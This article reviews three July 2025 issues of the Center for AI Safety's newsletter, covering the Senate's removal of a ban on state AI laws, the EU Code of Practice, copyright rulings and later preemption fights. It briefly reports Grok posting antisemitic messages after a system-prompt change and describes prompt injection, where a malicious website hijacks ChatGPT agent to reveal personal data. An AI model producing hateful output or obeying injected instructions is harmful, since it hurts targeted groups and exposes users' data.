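# The AI Safety Newsletter in July 2025: the state-law moratorium, the EU Code of Practice, Grok and the AI Action Plan

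## The newsletter and its three issues of July 2025

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free publication about artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, publishes it. CAIS also does safety research, helps build the field of safety researchers and advocates for safety standards. In 2023 it wrote a one-sentence public statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed the statement, as CAIS reported in *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

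The *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 April 2023. CAIS writes it for a general audience and tells readers they need no technical background. CAIS has described the newsletter as weekly, though by July 2025 the issues came about two weeks apart. It is still being published, and its archive lists issue 86 under 24 November 2026.

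Issues 58, 59 and 60 came out on 3, 15 and 31 July 2025. That month, the US Senate struck a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, the European Union published a code of practice for the makers of large AI models, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, and the White House released its AI Action Plan.

### Format and authorship

Each of the three issues has two main stories and a list of short items titled "In Other News". Issues 59 and 60 sort that list into government, industry and civil society, while issue 58 has a single list of six items. The main stories consist of short paragraphs, many of which open with a bold sentence stating the point. Some of these sentences report facts and others give CAIS's judgments or forecasts, without labels to distinguish them.

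The newsletter's feed credits all three issues to Corin Katzke, but it lists only one name per issue and may leave out co-authors. Katzke's credits go back to October 2023. In late 2026 the bylines are Laura Hiscott, CAIS's director Dan Hendrycks and CAIS itself.

### CAIS's own part in AI legislation

CAIS also takes part in the politics that its newsletter covers. Its 2024 review of the year lists advocacy as one of three pillars of its work, along with research and field-building. Its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced. In California, an outside group that sponsors a bill promotes it and often helps to draft it.

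SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable in some cases. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A California State Senate press release on the veto includes, among statements from the bill's co-sponsors, one from Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund, who called the bill urgent and common sense.

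CAIS disclosed the co-sponsorship in issue 42, two days after the veto. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Safety Newsletter* reproduces the episode notes that contain the disclosure. Katzke did not repeat it in July 2025, although issue 58 led with a measure that would have discouraged states from passing laws like the one CAIS had co-sponsored, and issue 59 carried an item on Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53. This doesn't make the reporting wrong, but it does mean that the commentary on state regulation comes from an interested party. However, Peter Salib, a law professor who advises CAIS on law and policy, told S&P Global that state regulation was not "some unalloyed good".

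The newsletter also had smaller ties to its sources and subjects. Three of the six news items in issue 58 link to AI Frontiers, a commentary site that CAIS promotes at the foot of every issue. One of the three links is to an article by Kristin O'Donoghue that opposes the ban on state laws, so it gives readers the same view as the newsletter. Hendrycks wrote the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Wang is the central figure in issue 59's second story.

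### The balance of the three issues

CAIS also releases each issue as a narrated podcast. My Podcast Data lists the chapter times, which show roughly how much of the issue each story took up. The percentages below are shares of the whole recording, and a short introduction accounts for the rest.

| Issue | Lead story | Second story | News list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (3 July) | Senate vote on state AI laws: 2 min 29 s (27%) | Copyright rulings: 4 min 15 s (47%) | 1 min 45 s (19%) |
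| 59 (15 July) | EU Code of Practice: 4 min 19 s (46%) | Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1 min 27 s (15%) | 3 min 6 s (33%) |
| 60 (31 July) | AI Action Plan: 7 min 2 s (45%) | ChatGPT agent and Mathematical Olympiad: 5 min 12 s (33%) | 2 min 53 s (18%) |

The copyright story in issue 58 was well over one and a half times as long as the Senate story, so the headline is a poor guide to the issue's contents.

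### Issue 58: the Senate vote and the copyright rulings

The lead story of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* covers the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium, a proposed ban of up to ten years on states regulating AI. The underlying legal idea is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The Senate's version was less direct and would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Adam Thierer, a supporter of the measure at a free-market think tank, said he would have preferred outright preemption, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*. The moratorium could have affected laws already in force, such as state rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes, as Clare Duffy noted in *US Senate Votes To Strike Controversial AI Regulation Moratorium*.

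The second story covered two rulings from the last week of June. In both cases, authors had sued an AI company for training large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, on their books without permission. Both companies argued fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market.

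Judge William Alsup ruled for Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, on the training itself. He found that its highly transformative purpose favoured Anthropic, while the expressive nature of the books counted against it. The third factor also favoured Anthropic, because copying the books whole was reasonably necessary for training. On the fourth, he noted that Anthropic's guardrails had kept Claude from releasing copies or knockoffs of the books. He held that copyright law does not protect authors from competition with the flood of new books Claude might help produce, and compared this concern to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

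Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the case against Meta, agreed with Alsup on the first three factors but rejected his view of the fourth. Chhabria replied that a schoolchild learning to write is nothing like a product that lets one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta won only because the authors had neither argued nor shown that its models harmed the market for their books.

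Both judges accepted that LLMs may soon produce many rivals to human-written books. They disagreed about whether the Copyright Act recognises this "indirect displacement" as a harm when the new books copy nothing from the old ones. Katzke explained the point well, but wrote in a subheading that Chhabria had "reached the opposite conclusion". This overstates the disagreement, since both defendants won. The difference matters most for later plaintiffs, who would know from Chhabria's order what evidence to bring.

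Katzke also suggested that Alsup's order might have set a precedent had Chhabria not disagreed. But a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above both judges, had yet to rule on AI and fair use. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic case had indicated that they would appeal there. Alsup had allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but not to download millions of volumes from pirate libraries, and he sent the piracy claim to trial. In September 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

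One of the six short items at the end covers CyberGym, a new cybersecurity test from the University of California, Berkeley. The LLMs that the researchers evaluated found 15 previously unknown flaws in large software projects.

### Issue 59: the Code of Practice, Meta's new laboratory and two sentences on Grok

Nearly half of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* is about the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published on 10 July that sets out ways to comply with the AI Act.

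The first item under "Industry" in the news list has two sentences about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Katzke reported that Grok had been explicitly antisemitic on X, Musk's social network, the week before, and linked the behaviour to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before any user's message. Katzke thought the change "perhaps unintentional", and quoted a line telling Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The issue does not include the word "MechaHitler", the name Grok had given itself in some of the posts. The next item covers the release of Grok 4, xAI's new model, and its leading scores on several standard tests.

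The second main story covered Meta's spending and hiring for AI. The company had paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI. It merged all its AI groups into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Wang in charge as chief AI officer. "Superintelligence" here means AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. To staff the division, Meta made larger pay offers than any before in the industry. Katzke cited a Reuters report that Meta had offered OpenAI employees up to $100 million, and an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a typical leadership package was around $200 million over four years. Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, reportedly left for more than that. Meta also raised its forecast of capital spending for 2025 to as much as $72 billion, and SemiAnalysis described temporary "tent" sites able to house clusters of AI chips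 drawing a gigawatt of power.

Katzke concluded that Meta had created a well-funded competitor in the race to superintelligence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already raised pay, and smaller companies might no longer be able to afford frontier work. The pay figures come from press reports and an outside estimate, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. Katzke did not mention that Wang had co-written CAIS's strategy paper four months earlier, though the issue's footer links to it.

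### Issue 60: the Action Plan, ChatGPT agent and the Olympiad

The longest of the six main stories covers the AI Action Plan and opens the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*. The plan, a White House document dated 23 July, recommends AI measures to federal agencies. Katzke praised its safety policies but raised concerns about several other parts, including its call to export American AI to allied countries. The plan also endorses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Katzke thought encouraging the release of dangerous open-weight models would be bad policy, but found that the plan's specific measures didn't do this.

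The second story began with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. It combined the ordinary chatbot with Operator, which could use a web browser, and Deep Research, which searched for sources and wrote reports. It had its own virtual computer and could book flights, make slides and buy things online. Users could also connect it to their email and calendar.

Katzke wrote that ChatGPT agent had reached state-of-the-art performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but Grok 4 scored higher according to figures in the same paragraph. The agent scored 23% without tools and 41.6% with tools such as a browser and computer code, while Grok 4 scored 25.4% and 44.4%. Katzke did not mention that CAIS had made the test with Scale AI. On an internal OpenAI benchmark of economically important tasks, the agent reportedly did better than people nearly half the time. Katzke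 was more careful with this result, calling it "an incredible claim that has yet to be reproduced".

An agent that can act on the web with a user's data can also do more damage. One danger OpenAI described is prompt injection, in which a malicious website contains text designed to take over the agent's behaviour, for instance to make it reveal personal information. ChatGPT agent was also the first system OpenAI treated as a "high" biological and chemical risk, which under the company's rules meant it could give meaningful help to non-experts who wanted to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse such requests, added automatic monitoring, and offered rewards to researchers who found ways around the safeguards.

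The story ended with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. OpenAI and Google each announced in July that a model had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. A few human contestants solved all six. Google had reached the silver standard the year before with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which specialised in problems of this type. According to Katzke, the 2025 results came from general reasoning models. OpenAI let its model think for hours at a time, and Google's worked in ordinary language. In June 2026, CAIS reported in issue 74 that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős. The mathematician Timothy Gowers called this the first really clear case of AI solving a well-known open problem.

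### US and EU law on 1 July 2025

On the day of the Senate vote, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law and left regulation largely to the states, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Regulation Moratorium Dropped from Bill in Victory for States*. Colorado had a consumer-protection law for AI, and other states had rules on deepfakes. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California had no law on frontier models after Newsom's veto. In the EU, the AI Act had been in force since 1 August 2024, and most of its provisions were then due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Its bans on practices such as social scoring already applied. The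 duties for general-purpose models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks, were to begin on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code meant to help companies meet those duties had been planned for May, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but it had still not been published on 1 July.

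## How the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws

### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. One clause would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting federal rules in place of the state ones.

This clause conflicted with the Senate's rules on budget bills. Most Senate legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. The Republicans were relying on budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budget effect out of such bills, and a ban on state laws neither raises nor spends federal money.

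Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on funding, as The Texas Tribune (2025) explained. A state could still regulate AI, but it would lose access to federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to extend high-speed internet. The Senate text also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

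Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advises on whether provisions comply with the chamber's rules. In late June she ruled that the condition could apply only to the bill's $500 million in new broadband money, the Center for AI Safety reported in issue 58. Cruz could not attach it to the $42.45 billion that Congress had already appropriated.

The ruling removed most of the threat by limiting the condition to $500 million, about 1.2% of the $42.45 billion in older broadband money. States don't receive equal shares of broadband funds, but under an even split, each would have risked $10 million under the ruling, compared with about $850 million if the condition had covered the older money. Many states could have given up $10 million to keep their AI laws, and Katzke made a similar point in the newsletter.

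Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said on 25 June that the new text still held the older $42 billion hostage, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025) said the revised version restricted access only to the new $500 million fund. The Reuters account fits the parliamentarian's ruling, and Cantwell was leading the campaign against the provision. Still, the doubt hurt the moratorium politically. Axios reported that some Republicans disliked it because it put popular internet grants at risk.

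### The deal with Blackburn and its collapse

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the moratorium, announced a compromise with Cruz on Sunday 29 June. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some kinds of state law, including laws on child safety online and on artists' voices. The exemption for artists' voices mattered in Nashville because Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, protects musicians from unauthorised AI imitations of their voices.

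Even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics thought this condition would weaken the enforcement of any state AI rule, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Their worry was reasonable, because a law that makes a chatbot company check users' ages burdens the company by design, and courts would have had to decide how much burden was too much.

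Blackburn abandoned the deal late on Monday 30 June. In a statement quoted by CFO Dive, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. On the Senate floor she complained that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had acted.

*Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), from the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor, lists Blackburn as the amendment's proposer and gives its purpose as striking "the section relating to support for artificial intelligence". The Senate agreed to it by 99 votes to 1 in record vote 363, some time after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. The vote came during a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a session of many quick votes on amendments. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the wider budget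 bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Later that day the Senate passed the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

The senators struck a ten-year ban, as Cantwell's committee release said. Cruz had withdrawn the five-year compromise and left the original period in the bill. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) incorrectly called it a five-year ban.

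### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

The moratorium had already lost by the time the Senate voted. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the measure, also thought that only hours earlier it might have survived.

Cruz then proposed to adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Senators who had been ready to support the compromise had to choose publicly between striking a provision that was already set to fail and voting to keep it over their own governors' objections. Nearly all of them, including Cruz, voted to strike it. The count therefore doesn't show how many senators opposed preemption, or even how many would have opposed the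 five-year version.

The opposition outside the Senate is better evidence that the measure was unpopular. Seventeen Republican governors objected, led by Arkansas's Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term. So did 40 state attorneys general and state legislators from all 50 states. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it.

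### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state and local rules would slow American companies and help China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. One defender, quoted in eWeek's *Trump’s 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws*, said any Republican who voted to remove the measure was giving "a massive gift to communist China".

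A week after the bill passed, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, made a more developed argument for a pause on legislation in his letter *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (Ng, 2025). He argued that few people understand a technology when it is new, and the press repeats exaggerated claims about its benefits and dangers. Some companies use the resulting fear to lobby for rules that hurt open-source developers and other competitors. Regulators later learn which risks are real, so Ng concluded that a pause would stop the worst rules from passing before then.

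Ng also distinguished between regulating applications and regulating the technology. He supported bans on non-consensual deepfake pornography, for example, but compared California's SB 1047 to holding a hammer's maker liable for what a buyer does with it. He conceded that a ten-year moratorium might have been "a step too far" and suggested one of about two years, limited to the most problematic proposals.

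However, Ng's examples weaken the case for a moratorium. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Texas legislators heavily cut back their AI bill before the governor signed it. In both states, the ordinary political process removed the provisions Ng disliked. The moratorium was also much broader than his argument required. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that it would have blocked, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving vehicles.

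The main objection was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with, so companies would have escaped the 50 sets of rules without having to follow a national one. Opponents thought this mattered most for child safety. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to senators that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Sanders and other Republican governors also argued that protecting residents is a state's own business.

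The China argument is harder to assess because, although compliance costs are real, supporters mostly asserted rather than showed that they would be large enough to affect the race with China. The patchwork argument is stronger, especially for laws on how companies build models, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. But it supports a single national standard, which the 2025 moratorium did not contain.

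### The newsletter's account against the record

The Center for AI Safety's story in issue 58 gets the sequence of events right and explains the parliamentarian's ruling clearly. Katzke also noted that Cruz voted for the amendment because he lacked support, which keeps readers from taking 99–1 at face value. But the story contains some errors and omissions:

- It describes the Byrd Rule as prohibiting policy provisions in budget bills. The rule is narrower than that, which is why a funding condition could pass where a plain ban could not.
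- It places Blackburn's withdrawal on Tuesday. Her statement came out late on Monday, and the amendment bears Monday's date.
- It says that she withdrew after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others reportedly contacted her. It leaves out her own stated reason.
- It mentions the compromise's exemptions but not the "undue or disproportionate burden" test, which was the main reason to doubt them.

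Katzke also gave no argument for the moratorium, which is understandable in a short news item. But CAIS had co-sponsored a state AI bill through its advocacy arm, and readers would have learned more if the item had included the best case for the moratorium.

### The executive order of December 2025

The campaign for preemption continued after the vote. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it. The AI Action Plan, published three weeks later, included a clause on withholding federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules. In December Republican leaders dropped another attempt at preemption from the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers often attach unrelated measures.

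On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and rules made under them override state law. The order instead gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states, as Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, set out:

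- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states.
- **Funding.** The commerce secretary was to identify burdensome laws and make the states concerned ineligible for BEAD money. Other agencies were to look for grants they could use in the same way.
- **Federal rules.** The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to apply its ban on deceptive practices to state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
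- **Legislation.** White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress, while leaving alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own purchasing.

The order thus revived the link between AI laws and broadband money five months after the Senate had removed it.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) covered the order in *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. The section heading said that the order "Blocks State AI Laws", but CAIS correctly explained in the text that the order could not override them on its own. CAIS also judged that the states had achieved little in a year of great effort, because governors vetoed major bills or legislators diluted them, and that the public fights had hardened industry and White House opposition. This assessment was too gloomy, since California had enacted its frontier-model law, SB 53, that September, and New York's RAISE Act,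 which CAIS thought Hochul might veto, also became law.

The order did not deter other states. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press (AP) that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 and that Republicans wrote some of them. In Illinois, a bill on the largest AI developers passed with nearly unanimous support.

### Colorado, Minnesota and the courts

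The same AP story, published by ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported on 14 June that the White House had shown no sign of challenging a state's AI law in court or withholding money. This conflicts with Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April.

The Justice Department's own announcement shows that AP's statement was wrong as written. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's SB24-205, a law against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene, meaning it asked to become a party to the case. It was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to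 Colorado AI law* (2026). AP's statement, made seven weeks after the filing, is correct only in the narrow sense that xAI, not the government, started the case.

The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. It required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, but exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In the department's view, the requirement would make companies treat people differently by race and sex, and the exemption openly permitted them to do so.

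Colorado replaced the law in May, before a court had decided these questions. The new version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them and giving them a chance to correct errors. Federal pressure may have contributed, but industry had criticised the original law since 2024 and Colorado had already delayed it, so the lawsuit can't fully explain the change.

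The FTC (2026) responded to the executive order on 1 July 2026 by proposing a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a federal law overrides a state law without containing an explicit provision to do so. The proposal appeared almost four months after its deadline, and Colorado had already replaced the law that served as the proposal's main example, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* pointed out.

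In August the Justice Department also supported xAI against Minnesota, which had banned "nudify" tools that use AI to make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that this time the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The filing seems to conflict with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

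### The preemption bills of 2026

Supporters of preemption in Congress began to offer federal rules in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

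Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards.

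Safety groups objected anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current minimum in state law into a national maximum. That concern is serious because AI changes quickly, and states couldn't respond to new risks in model development until the three years ran out. But the draft answers the main objection of 2025, that preemption would leave nothing in place of the state laws.

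Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over a different package, which combined narrower preemption with protections for children and artists. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that the House draft was unlikely to be the main AI policy bill in that Congress.

By September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The negotiators had not published a text and still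 disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Length | Federal rules offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | AI regulation in general | 10 years | None |
| Senate text, June 2025 | The same, as a condition of broadband money | 10 years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | The same, with conditional exemptions | 5 years | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Published risk plans, with fines |
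| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, exact scope unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care, power to block releases |

Sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. But by the end of September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything on AI before the November elections except a weak measure on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

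The Democrats won both chambers in those elections and will control them from January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Trump can veto these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, nevertheless thought legislation was more likely than most people expected, because Democrats could attach it to bills that Congress has to pass each year.

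A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, without accompanying federal rules, is now unlikely to pass. A deal that combines federal safety rules with some preemption of state laws is more plausible, because Trahan and Klobuchar have both worked on one and Trump wants a single national framework. Smith (2026) also expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thought a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

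## The EU Code of Practice and Grok's antisemitic posts

### What the AI Act left open

While Congress argued over who should regulate AI, the EU already had one law for all its member states. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. But the Act doesn't explain how to do any of this, so developers couldn't know how much testing was enough and regulators had no agreed standard for judging it.

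The Code of Practice fills that gap. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter has a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk can skip the documentation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

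The Act defines systemic risk by what the most advanced models can do and how widely the harm could spread. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training exceeds a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, though the Center for AI Safety described this threshold as the definition in issue 59. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Treating the threshold as a presumption matters because developers keep finding ways to build stronger models with less computing power.

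### One model release under the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is 40 pages long. To see how it works, suppose a company plans a 1 March launch for a model that finds security flaws in software better than any model on the market. The company notifies the Commission on 4 January that the model meets the Act's threshold.

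The company first needs a safety framework, a document describing how it will assess and manage risk. It must approve the framework by 1 February, four weeks after the notification, and at least two weeks before the launch. Within five business days of approval, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

**Identifying the risks.** Every company must consider four named risks:

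- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It then writes scenarios for each risk. One might involve a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

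To analyse the risks, the company tests the model and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. Its testers must get as much out of the model as a real attacker could, and they need access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

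The company decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with risk tiers it has set itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and attackers can get around safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company can't proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

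The procedure's main weakness is that the Code doesn't set a common limit for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, but two companies could still reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

To mitigate these risks, the company might train this model to refuse requests for working attack code, filter its outputs and give early access only to vetted users. It must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, its security must account for insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. The Code doesn't name state-backed hackers in this minimum, but a company must include them if it expects them.

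The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by 1 March with the test results, the reasons for going ahead and the model's system prompt. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

After the launch, the company must monitor how people use the model and give suitable outside evaluators free access to it. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the Model Report at least every six months while the model is among the company's most capable, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

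**Reporting incidents.** If criminals do use the model to break into a hospital, the company has to send an initial report soon after it learns of the model's involvement. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
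| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident.

Katzke condensed all this into three steps and correctly noted that initial incident reports are due within days. Katzke also wrote that the Code formalises some existing industry practices, such as publishing safety frameworks, while CSET thought the chapter went far beyond current practice. Both are right about different parts of it, because leading companies already published frameworks and test results. They had not had to give a regulator a full report on each model or meet fixed deadlines for reporting incidents.

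### What a company gains by signing

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance through other means. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

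Katzke went further and overstated the Code's legal effect, writing that EU regulators "will assume" that a company following the Code also complies with the Act. The Code's opening page states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act grants a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised European standards, which are separate from the Code. A signatory has an easier way to show that it complies, but the AI Office can still find that it does not.

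### Who signed

Katzke predicted that providers would likely comply with the Code. On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list of September 2026 was shorter, with 21 full signatories:

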